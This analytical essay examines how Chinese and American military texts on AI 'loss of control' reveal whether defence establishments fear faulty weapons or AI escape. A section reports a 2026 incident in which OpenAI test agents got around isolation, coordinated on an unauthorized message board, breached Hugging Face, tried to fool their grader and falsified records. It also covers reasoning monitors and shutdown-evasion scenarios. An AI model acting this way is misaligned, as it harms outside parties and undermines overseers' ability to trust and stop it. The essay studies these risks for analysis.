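# Military writings on the controllability of AI as evidence of what defence establishments believe

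## Why military texts are read for beliefs about AI control

Officers, military academics and defence officials in China and the United States have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) may behave unpredictably or escape human control. Foreign analysts read these warnings as evidence of what each defence establishment believes. The warnings are hard to interpret because an officer who expects a drone to hit the wrong truck and an officer who expects a future AI to evade shutdown can describe their concerns in nearly the same words.

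### The PLA and its three stages of modernization

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's entire military, including its navy and air force. It serves the Chinese Communist Party first and the Chinese state second, and it answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Commission enforces political discipline as well as military readiness. *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025), a newsletter on Chinese military affairs, describes a January 2025 meeting of the Commission's discipline inspection body under He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Commission. Days earlier, new guidelines had spelled out which failures of political discipline and military preparedness warranted punishment. PLA authors write within this system. The military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and its National Defense University belong to the same hierarchy as the combat units.

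Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave it engines and armour. Informatization (信息化) adds computers and networks for command, precision strikes and operations in space and cyberspace. Intelligentization (智能化), the current ambition, adds AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) cites a 2017 speech in which Xi told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also to speed up intelligentization. The government's defence white papers changed at about the same pace. In 2015 Beijing was planning for "informatized local wars". By 2019, Iida notes in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, it was describing intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons, as "on the horizon".

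Intelligentization has no settled definition. Bresnick calls the definitions purposefully vague and notes that, as of 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for this kind of war. He uses the term to cover AI and other advanced technologies for any defence purpose, whereas Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, ties it to weapons systems based on AI. PLA authors also disagree about how large a change is coming. Iida contrasts Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University, who expect a military revolution to follow those of gunpowder and the steam engine, with Wang Li of a Chinese electronics corporation, who thinks AI continues what informatization began. This disagreement probably affects what each side fears. Someone who regards military AI as better computing will look first for problems that computers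 already have, such as jamming and bad data, while someone who expects a break with the past will be more open to the possibility of a danger that no army has met before.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense gives this definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, and the Red Cross uses almost the same one. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains that sensors in these weapons pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile that people set in advance.

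A weapon doesn't need much intelligence to meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under that definition.

Writers on the subject usually describe human control by the person's place in a decision loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out* of the loop, no person takes part once the weapon is running. Just Security matches the first arrangement roughly to what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The second is closest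 to the Pentagon's operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Outlook India says the loop terms are not universally agreed legal categories.

Real weapons can be hard to classify as having a human in the loop or on the loop. In July 2026 Russian operators steered a drone towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and its software then apparently selected the propane tanks as the target. Three people died. Whether a human was in the loop depends on whether one counts the operators' choice of location or the software's apparent choice of target. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes from this case that a weapon's autonomy depends partly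 on its engineering and partly on a military's choice to let it act.

PLA authors often make the human role depend on the level of command. In Iida's summary, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science would give machines command authority in fast tactical work such as missile defence and let them take over part of campaign planning. At the strategic level, humans would still decide when a war starts and ends and control any weapon that can kill on a large scale. Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 for the research organization CNA. They found that most writers held a position close to this one, while a minority expected machines to replace humans in war completely.

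Their survey also found that many of the writers who insist on human command seemed to be following Marxist and Maoist teaching, in which people are the decisive factor in war. An author can repeat that teaching without holding any view on whether AI might escape its makers' control. The Party also has political reasons for wanting no rival source of orders inside its army.

### How a weapon differs from a general AI agent

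Commanders decide whether a human is in the loop. If they take the human out, they can usually put one back, at the latest before the next launch. They would lose that choice if an AI system escaped, meaning that it pursued its own course and humans could no longer correct or stop it.

A weapon with a narrow task is unlikely to cause a lasting loss of human control. A Harpy drone searches for a radar, dives on it and destroys itself along with it. It may hit the wrong radar and kill people, but it can't persuade a technician to launch another, and the harm ends when the drones run out. An AI agent is software that takes an objective, works out the steps and carries them out, often across several computer systems. A *general* agent could do this over a wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go further, matching or exceeding humans at most intellectual work. Such a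 system might be dangerous even without a weapon, because it could act through networks and through the people who trust its advice. If it were capable enough, it might also anticipate attempts to shut it down.

Military planners have become interested in AI agents. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall among the Pentagon's categories, which sort weapons by who selects the target. An agent that drafts the plan of attack may shape every engagement without selecting a target in that sense.

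Some Chinese proposals occupy the same middle ground. Iida describes a "cloud brain" proposed by Li Minghai, a scholar at the National Defense University. This network would link scattered units, sit at the centre of command, and reconfigure itself after a cyberattack so that it could keep making decisions. Li counts this resilience as an advantage, but a command system built to survive an enemy's attempt to disable it may also be hard for its owner to disable. Li also anticipates that, if neural networks keep advancing, AI could deepen its self-awareness and make strategic decisions without human involvement. So a PLA text about "intelligent systems" may concern a homing munition, a staff tool or something close to AGI, and a warning about control means something different in each case.

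### Why a rival wants to know

Some proposals for AI deterrence depend on what rival states fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang outlined a regime of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state tries to gain AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They argue that rivals have a motive for sabotage whatever the outcome, because the winner may use a powerful AI against them or lose control of it and endanger everybody.

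The second motive applies only to a government that thinks an AI could escape control. If Chinese commanders feared an American AI that works but gave no thought to one that escapes, they would still have a reason to sabotage American projects. But they would have little reason to slow their own, apart from the threat of sabotage in return. An American negotiator who argued for mutual restraint by citing a common danger would be appealing to a fear the Chinese side did not have. If commanders worry about faulty weapons, the natural remedy is more testing, which they can do while racing.

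Military texts can discuss the control of AI in very different ways. In January 2025, *PLA Daily* printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, in which Rong and Hu (2025), two scholars at the National Defense University, ask, "Facing powerful AGI in the future, can we truly control it?" The stated purpose of Directive 3000.09 includes guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems". The relevant failures are those that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that operators did not mean to attack.

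The Chinese writers Rong and Hu consider AI escape, while the American directive addresses misfires, but this difference may reflect the purposes of the two texts more than the beliefs behind them. Rong and Hu were asking a question in a newspaper's forum pages. The Department of Defense was setting rules for the design and approval of weapons, where nobody would expect a theory of AGI, whatever its officials privately believed. Rong and Hu also raise other fears on the same page, warning that countries will probably field immature AGI weapons and that AGI's speed leaves little space for strategic manoeuvre in a crisis. The American directive may also change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

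### Why open texts serve as evidence

The best evidence of what militaries believe about AI control would be the secret assessments they prepare for their own leaders, but outsiders do not have them. Civilian sources are not an adequate substitute. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in June 2025 that there was little sign of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI, but he acknowledged that he could not see what was happening in the defence sector.

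Open military writing is plentiful. Bresnick speaks of thousands of Chinese commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles. Analysts at RAND (2026) studied more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The argument for taking this material seriously is that its authors mostly write for one another. Bresnick thinks it unlikely that Chinese defence experts would deliberately mislead colleagues in specialist journals that few foreigners read. The argument is weaker for a newspaper such as *PLA Daily*, which anyone can read and whose editors check that its contents agree with military and Party positions.

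This evidence still has serious limits. Of the 59 papers that Bresnick examined most closely, 20 came from authors at the PLA or its academies, and most of the others came from the defence industry and civilian universities. Even the PLA authors may not know about the latest programmes or have permission to discuss them, and Bresnick does not claim that any of them influence policy. Because criticising the PLA can damage a career, he treats a recommendation that China develop a technology as an indirect admission that China lacks it. Censors may also have removed articles. From March 2025, new rules restricted what people in China may post online about the military. Morris and Gao expect the rules to reduce the supply of images, maps and reports of troop movements, which analysts could use to check whether the PLA behaves as its authors write.

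American texts are easier to access, but officials know that allies, Congress and adversaries will read the policies they publish, and they may choose their words accordingly.

To judge from such texts what a defence establishment believes, an analyst first lists the rival readings, since "loss of control" (失控 in Chinese) can mean a weapon's failure, a crisis that escalates faster than leaders can steer it, or AI escape. They next establish whose view the text represents, because a professor's column commits the institution to much less than a signed directive does. They then read the Chinese and American passages closely, in context, considering what kind of system each author has in mind. The analyst compares these readings with what the two militaries buy, which decisions they hand to machines, and what officers say when researchers ask them. Last, the analyst estimates how much more likely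 the whole body of evidence would be if the establishment believed in AI escape than if it merely distrusted its weapons, and adjusts the initial judgement only by that much.

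## Telling fear of faulty weapons from belief in AI escape

### Five things an author may fear

An officer who warns that AI may slip out of control could mean any of at least five dangers, only one of which is AI escape. The example sentences below are invented, because real authors often combine several fears in one paragraph.

The simplest fear is that a weapon will malfunction. A sensor breaks, the software misreads its data, or the weapon meets untested conditions, and it does something its operators did not intend. A sentence expressing this fear might read, "In heavy snow the system may mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle and fire on it." Malfunctions are an old problem, but AI makes them harder to predict because engineers often can't explain why a program that learned from examples classified an object as it did.

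Enemy takeover may look the same as malfunction to the operator, but somebody is causing it. An example of a warning about takeover is "The enemy could feed our drones false signals and turn them against our own positions." Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, points out that if a weapon goes on learning in the field, an adversary could manipulate what it learns. The enemy would then control the weapon, so it would still be under human control. Malfunction and enemy takeover both count as weapon failure.

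Conflict could escalate out of control even if every machine works as its makers intended. When both sides' systems respond within seconds, a skirmish may become a war before the leaders can confer. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles and found this worry in most of them. He quotes scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force who expect AI to "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises, where "uncontrollable" describes the crisis rather than the AI.

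Commanders may also defer to the machine, as in the prediction that "staff officers will approve whatever the system recommends, because it is usually right and nobody has time to check." A human is still in the loop, at least on paper, and the machine does not resist anyone, but people have stopped using the control they have.

An author who believes in AI escape might write, "Once the system works out that we may shut it down, it will take steps to prevent us." An author can believe this without thinking that machines are conscious or malicious. They need only believe that the system has an objective, that a shutdown would interfere with it, and that the system is capable enough to act on this.

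Some passages combine these fears. Bresnick cites authors who worry that countries will rush AI systems into service without proper testing, and that a malfunction could then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation". Here "uncontrolled" describes the escalation of the conflict, so an analyst who counted every use of the word as evidence of belief in AI escape would misclassify this passage.

### The off-switch test

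An analyst can sort such passages by asking whether better testing and a working off-switch would remove the danger the author describes. If they would, the author fears weapon failure. If the author expects the system to stop people from correcting it, for instance by hiding what it does or copying itself elsewhere, the author believes in AI escape.

The test concerns the danger as the author sees it. The analyst may think real off-switches are much less dependable than the author supposes, but that is a disagreement about AI and doesn't change what the author believes.

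| Fear | Would better testing remove it? | Would a working off-switch remove it? | Does the system defeat correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Enemy takeover | Partly, since the enemy looks for what the testers missed | Yes, unless the enemy controls the switch | No, the enemy does |
| Runaway escalation | No, if every system already works as intended | Only if leaders use it in time | No |
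| Commanders deferring to the machine | No, and a good test record may deepen their trust | Only if someone is willing to press it | No |
| AI escape | Not reliably, since a capable system might behave well only while people are testing it | No, because the system keeps people from using it or survives it | Yes |

Runaway escalation and deference show why the analyst needs both halves of the test. Neither testing nor an off switch would fix these problems. In a crisis, for example, leaders may leave their systems running because they expect the side that switches off first to lose. But neither problem involves a machine resisting its operators. An analyst who asked only whether a switch would help would therefore misread much of the writing about escalation as belief in AI escape.

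An author's recommendation of an off switch also doesn't show which of the two fears lies behind it. In September 2025 two bodies under China's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding civilian document. Its drafters do not rule out a future AI suddenly becoming far more intelligent, acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. This scenario, which Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes in full, is plainly one of AI escape. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. To someone who read only about those measures, the drafters would seem to fear only weapon failure.

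The failure that a text describes is better evidence of its author's beliefs than the remedy it proposes. Almost everyone who writes about AI risk wants an off-switch, including people who doubt that it would stop a very capable system, since they may think it will work if somebody presses it early enough. An analyst should therefore look for what the author expects the system to do when someone tries to switch it off. Many authors never say, and their warnings should not be counted as either fear of faulty weapons or belief in AI escape.

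### What the Chinese words leave open

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is 失控, which combines the characters for "lose" and "control". It can describe a skidding car, a crowd or an international crisis, so the word alone does not show who lost control or whether anything resisted them.

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together American and Chinese specialists for unofficial talks on AI in national security. The two teams saw a need for parallel glossaries, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute in Beijing, wrote the Tsinghua centre's entry on 失控 ("out of control") in December 2025. He found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI, so he put one together. Under his definition, an AI system is out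 of control if it does not operate in line with the objectives humans intended, *or* if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

The "or" makes the definition very broad. Its first half covers a drone that hits the wrong truck, and its second covers an AI that evades shutdown. Li Qiang also records a use of 失控 that fits neither half. In Framework 2.0, it can refer to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might obtain through an AI system even if the AI does nothing on its own initiative.

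Chinese writers have a more specific expression, 脱离人类控制, which means roughly "breaking away from human control". It appears in the framework's heading for its scenario of a self-replicating AI. But the English half of the Tsinghua CISS entry translates it as "loss of human control", almost the same words it uses for 失控. Someone who reads only the English can't tell that the drafters chose a stronger phrase, so an analyst should check the original Chinese whenever a translated passage contains "loss of control".

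The opposite of 失控 ("loss of control") is 可控 ("controllable"). Officials often use 可控 in a list of desirable qualities. Framework 2.0, for example, calls for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). An author who repeats this phrase wants control but may not have considered how humans could lose it. The word can also refer to content. Where Framework 2.0 discusses chatbot filters, it means that the model does not produce text officials consider undesirable.

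可控 ("controllable") is also easy to mistranslate when it follows 自主. 自主 means "autonomous" when applied to a weapon, but DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) translates the industrial policy term 自主创新 as "indigenous innovation" or "independent innovation". The common phrase 自主可控 usually describes technology that China can make for itself and that foreign suppliers can't cut off. Translating this use as "autonomous and controllable" makes a remark about supply chains look like one about AI safety.

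The phrase 人在回路 means "human in the loop". Writers can add a character to specify whether the person is in the loop (中), on it (上) or outside it (外). Without that character, the intended arrangement may be unclear. The phrase is still useful for the off-switch test, because an author who offers it as a sufficient remedy must think that a person could stop the machine. That is a reason to read the warning as fear of weapon failure.

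The term 智能化 ("intelligentized") is a poor guide to how intelligent a system is. According to Kania, Chinese military scientists write about "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than about "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). The PLA's official dictionary defined "AI weapon" as early as 2011, and a weapon met the definition if it used AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. A missile with good target recognition could qualify. To English readers, a warning about "intelligent weapons" suggests machines with plans of their own, but the Chinese author may have meant missiles with better seekers.

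### General-purpose AI or AGI

The most disputed of these terms is 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a language model that drafts letters and writes code. A PLA author who worries about controlling 通用人工智能 may be thinking about a machine that could outwit its operators, or about a chatbot that gives a staff officer bad advice.

Johnson (2025) argued that Party sources and policy documents since 2017 show a continuous interest in AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that Beijing is directing an effort to build AGI, says that 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. If he is right, documents that use the term can't establish Johnson's conclusion unless something else in them shows that the drafters meant AGI.

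William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think this worry is overblown. They told Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the characters. But CSET's translators chose "general purpose artificial intelligence" for Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an article about a scientist who wants China to pursue several routes to it, including modelling human cognition.

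The same dispute arose over China's latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026. The plan calls for the country to "explore paths for developing" 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能发展路径). In an online forum thread titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant objected that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was probably the better translation. Under that translation, the government wants more versatile software rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI).

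Hannas and Chang's evidence is strongest where an author uses the letters "AGI", as Rong and Hu did in *PLA Daily*. Where only the Chinese characters appear, an analyst should look at the abilities the author attributes to the system. Even a clear reference to AGI does not show that the author believes in AI escape, since someone can expect machines to match human intelligence and still obey.

When an author uses several of these words together, the sentence can be read in more ways. For example, the invented but ordinary sentence 要防止智能化武器失控 could be translated as "We must prevent AI-enabled weapons from going astray" or "We must prevent intelligent weapons from escaping our control." Both translations are defensible, and a reader can't choose between them if the quotation stops at 失控. The first is better if the author's next sentence calls for more trials under jamming. The second is better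 if the author goes on to say that the weapon might ignore or evade a recall order to finish its mission.

### Does fear of unpredictability imply belief in escape?

Some readers will think all this sorting unnecessary. Military authors in both countries call AI unpredictable, and perhaps anyone who believes that is already committed to believing in AI escape. The argument would run as follows:

1. The author believes that the system will sometimes act in ways nobody predicted.
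2. People can correct only the faults they foresee, because they design their tests and safeguards around those faults.
3. So the system will sometimes act in ways nobody can correct.
4. A system that acts in ways nobody can correct has escaped human control.
5. So the author believes, or ought to believe, that the system may escape.

Premise 2 has some support in how Chinese engineers define control. Li Qiang cites a 2024 work on command and control in which controlling something requires the ability to assess it clearly and accurately and to adjust the process accordingly. If nobody can assess why a neural network acts as it does, its operators already lack part of what this definition requires.

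Still, premise 2 is false as it stands, because a system can be unpredictable but correctable. A fuse cuts off the current whatever caused the surge, so the electrician who installed it didn't have to foresee the cause, and an off-switch can work the same way. Conversely, a gunner can calculate very accurately where an ordinary artillery shell will land but cannot call it back.

The shell is also a counterexample to premise 4. Nobody can correct it once it is in the air, but it has not escaped in the relevant sense because it isn't pursuing a course of its own. The final step has a separate weakness, because people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Even if unpredictability did imply escape, an officer might never have drawn that inference, and a defence establishment that has not drawn it will not plan for escape.

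A defender of the argument can reply that being unpredictable and being uncorrectable differ only in degree. An off-switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, the signal reaches every copy of the system, and the system responds as its designers expected. Each of these becomes less certain as systems become faster, more numerous and more capable. At some point, people also can't predict how the system will react to an attempt to stop it. Li Qiang's entry gives this reply some support, because it ends with a diagram that puts absolute control and loss of control on a single scale. He also suggests borrowing two standards from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organize or plan its military actions. "Effective control" of a particular act requires proof that the state ordered it. By analogy, a commander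 might have overall control of an AI system without effective control of everything it does.

The reply is right that there is probably no sharp line at which a system stops being correctable. The argument still fails, because authors can place the systems they describe at very different points on the scale of correctability. A general who thinks that one drone in a thousand will fail to respond to a recall order places drones near one end, and someone who thinks that a future AI will disable the recall system places that AI near the other.

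Fear of faulty weapons and belief in AI escape also differ on why correction would fail. A broken radio does not become harder to repair because somebody is repairing it, but a system that escapes could respond to each attempt at correction by finding a way around it, making the next attempt harder. An enemy hacker could do this too, so an author who describes a weapon that resists its operators must also indicate who or what is behind the resistance. The word "unpredictable" conveys none of this, so without further detail it is weak evidence of belief in AI escape.

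### A drone that keeps attacking after its radio link fails

Suppose an author warns that a drone may go on attacking after it loses contact with its operator. The author is describing weapon failure, because the drone did nothing to break the link and the operator could call it off if the link came back. The drone may seem to have escaped because the off-switch no longer works, but the test assumes a working switch.

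Designers largely decide what a drone does after losing contact, and can make it return, land, circle or continue its mission. Kania reports a designer's claim that the GJ-1, a Chinese armed drone, can land by itself when it encounters unexpected conditions. A Chinese missile designer told an interviewer that commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or fire and forget them. Commanders who choose the last option deliberately give up the ability to stop the missile after launch.

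In 2018 China's delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons proposed banning the use of a category that it defined by five features, including "impossibility of termination" once someone has started the device. A drone without a radio link might seem to meet that condition, but the definition also required the weapon to be indiscriminate and to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania thinks the definition excludes the weapons that most militaries, including the PLA, are developing. China could therefore support a ban without giving up anything it wanted, so the definition is poor evidence of what the delegation feared.

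The verdict on the drone would change if the author wrote that it might cut its own link to avoid a recall.

### A swarm with emergent behaviour

The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another instead of each following its own pilot. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that nobody programmed into any single drone. If each drone stays close to its neighbours and flies towards any drone that reports a target, one false report could draw the whole swarm to a village, even though every drone followed its rules.

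Better testing would help less here than with a single drone, because a large swarm has far too many possible arrangements to test. This is why authors call swarms unpredictable. A swarm may still be easy to correct. If a stop order reaches every drone and takes priority over reports from neighbouring drones, the attack ends. If those reports take priority instead, the designers have made a mistake they can fix. An author who describes only these problems fears weapon failure.

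Fears about a swarm that learns during its mission are harder to classify. The last feature in China's 2018 definition is "evolution", meaning that the device expands its own functions by interacting with its environment. An author may fear that such a swarm will learn bad habits, on its own or from an enemy, which would be weapon failure. If the author instead warns that the swarm could learn to treat stop orders as obstacles to its mission and route its messages around them, that is a fear of AI escape, though on a small scale and only until the batteries run out. Most warnings about emergent behaviour fall somewhere between these two, so an analyst should not assume that they refer to disobedience.

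### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models worked as agents, each on its own task, and many of the tasks were impossible. The agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

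For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined records at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the automated scorer grading their tasks. Nobody had told them to carry out the attack, and some wrote in their recorded reasoning that it was outside the scope of the test.

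Several facts favour reading this as AI escape. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team began removing access that the agents had gained, and the repair also erased an earlier message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had built a new one by July 8. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, though all the cases were small experiments.

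The evidence against that reading is stronger. The people who led the July 5 repair did not know that the message board existed, so the agents that rebuilt it were not overcoming a deliberate attempt to stop them. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about tampering with transcripts were trying to deceive the scorer, not the humans. On July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. Some decided to wait for access to return, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. On July 19 OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and began stopping the test runs.

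Better safeguards would probably have ended the incident sooner. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Both figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the problem is fixable.

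By the off-switch test, this was not AI escape, because people could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. It doesn't fit comfortably under weapon failure either, since the agents were competent and crossed the boundary between two companies in pursuit of an aim that nobody had given them. The incident also doesn't show that such agents would accept a shutdown they saw coming. Resistance to shutdown was not among the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed on with OpenAI.

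Military authors can now cite the incident, and their wording may not show what they conclude from it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes, in a photo caption, agents that "escaped its control", meaning OpenAI's. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that "could allow for real loss of control". A PLA author could use 失控 to report either statement. An author who then recommends stricter isolation and faster alarms is treating the incident as an example of weapon failure, while one who expects the next group of agents to find and disable the alarm believes in AI escape.

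## Deciding whose view a military text expresses

Analysts need to establish whose view a warning expresses as well as what it means. A warning about uncontrollable AI commits the PLA to far more in a regulation than in one officer's journal article, which commits it to almost nothing. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* illustrates the difference with two books. Two colonels wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* as individuals thinking about the future of war. A team of 35 at the Academy of Military Science, which is directly under the Central Military Commission, wrote the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated the text with the relevant PLA departments. Specialists call the latter book authoritative, meaning that it states an institution's position rather than its author's.

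### A ranking of Chinese texts

Foreign specialists have long had more Chinese military writing than they know how to sort. RAND's *A Poverty of Riches*, edited by James Mulvenon and Andrew Yang, collects papers from a June 2001 conference in Washington that compared ways of studying the PLA through the internet and primary sources. By 2015 the supply had grown again. That year, Strategic Study India's *Observations on PLA Studies* described these writings as too unreliable to predict PLA activities on their own, but took the debates in them as proof that China was serious about building a modern military.

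In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) ranked Chinese official statements to tell when Beijing's threats were serious. During the 1978 border crisis with Vietnam, Chinese protests rose from local officials to the Foreign Ministry, and editorials in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, grew sharper. One on December 25 told Hanoi not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. Chinese troops attacked on February 17, 1979. The ranking therefore has some record of success with threats, but none with beliefs about AI, because no invasion or other event shows whether an author meant what he wrote.

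Applied to texts about AI, and extended to books and journals, the ranking runs from the most to the least authoritative as follows:

1. Central Military Commission guidelines and regulations. Godwin and Miller put statements by the Commission and its chairman at the top of the military hierarchy, and the whole PLA has to obey its rules. A regulation that required a shutdown device on every AI system would show what the PLA's leaders had decided, though perhaps not why.
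2. Defence white papers and ministry statements. These commit the government, and a formal statement in a ministry's name counts for more than its spokesman's answer at a press conference. They rank below the Commission's rules because they explain policy to the public and give no orders to troops.
3. *The Science of Military Strategy*. It contains the considered judgement of a leading military institution, but its authors advise the leadership and do not set policy.
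4. Unsigned commentary in *PLA Daily*. Editorials and "commentator articles" represent the newspaper as an institution. Godwin and Miller place them at least a step below the same kinds of article in *People's Daily*, which they consider the only newspaper whose commentary represents the Party's Central Committee. On military questions they also deserve less weight than *The Science of Military Strategy*, since they tend to pass on the leadership's current message and seldom work out a judgement of their own.
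5. Signed theory articles in *PLA Daily*. The author alone answers for the argument, although the editors thought it fit for the whole force to read.
6. Journal papers. Here too the author alone answers for the argument, and far fewer people will read it.

A text's rank indicates how far it commits an institution, but a higher-ranking text may be less honest. Researchers at CSET studied 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, choosing such low-ranking texts partly because critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". The researchers also thought high-level plans were a poor guide to what engineers were doing. A journal paper may therefore be the best evidence of what its author thinks while being the worst evidence of what the PLA has decided.

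A phrase can also carry more authority than the article that contains it. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, Blasko (2019) traced a set of slogans in which the PLA criticizes itself. According to the "Five Incapables" of 2015, for example, some officers cannot judge situations, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Five such slogans had appeared in 557 *PLA Daily* articles by the end of 2018. The PLA attributes these general assessments to chairmen of the Central Military Commission, and in 2016 it designed a series of exercises to correct the "Five Incapables". An officer who repeats the slogan in a signed article is passing on the leadership's assessment, so the article deserves more weight on this point than its place in the ranking suggests. A warning about AI escape would deserve the same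 extra weight if officers repeated it as a fixed formula, attributed it to Xi and cited it when they changed their training.

### The two publishers of *The Science of Military Strategy*

Two institutions publish books called *The Science of Military Strategy*, and analysts sometimes cite them as if they were the same book. The Academy of Military Science published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. A general who worked on all three told Kulacki that the first dealt with the Soviet Union, the second with the technologies of the 1991 Gulf War, and the third with what might come next (*Chinese Military Strategy*, 2017). The PLA's National Defense University published its own version in 2015 and a revised one in 2020. *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* (Kania, 2015) compares the 2015 version with the Academy's.

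The Academy's book has the stronger claim to represent the PLA. Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army Textbooks Science of Campaigns 2006 and Science of Strategy* (2015) quotes RAND analysts who considered all three Academy editions authoritative on PLA strategic thinking. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* is slightly more cautious, calling the book "generally authoritative", but it adds that the Academy shapes strategy more than comparable American institutions do. Joe McReynolds observed in the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)* that Western specialists study each new edition closely.

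Even this book is not a statement of policy. Kulacki met several people who wrote the 2013 edition, and they described it as an assessment for the rest of the defence establishment and for political leaders. They had written that China "can" launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an incoming attack. A foreigner might think this meant that China had the necessary technology, or that it planned to adopt the practice. They told Kulacki they meant only that such a launch would not break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They had not considered how foreigners would read the sentence, and their intended readers already knew what question it was meant to answer. A sentence such as "humans can control intelligent weapons" could be misread in the same way, since it could describe an engineering fact, a legal position or a requirement that designers have yet to meet.

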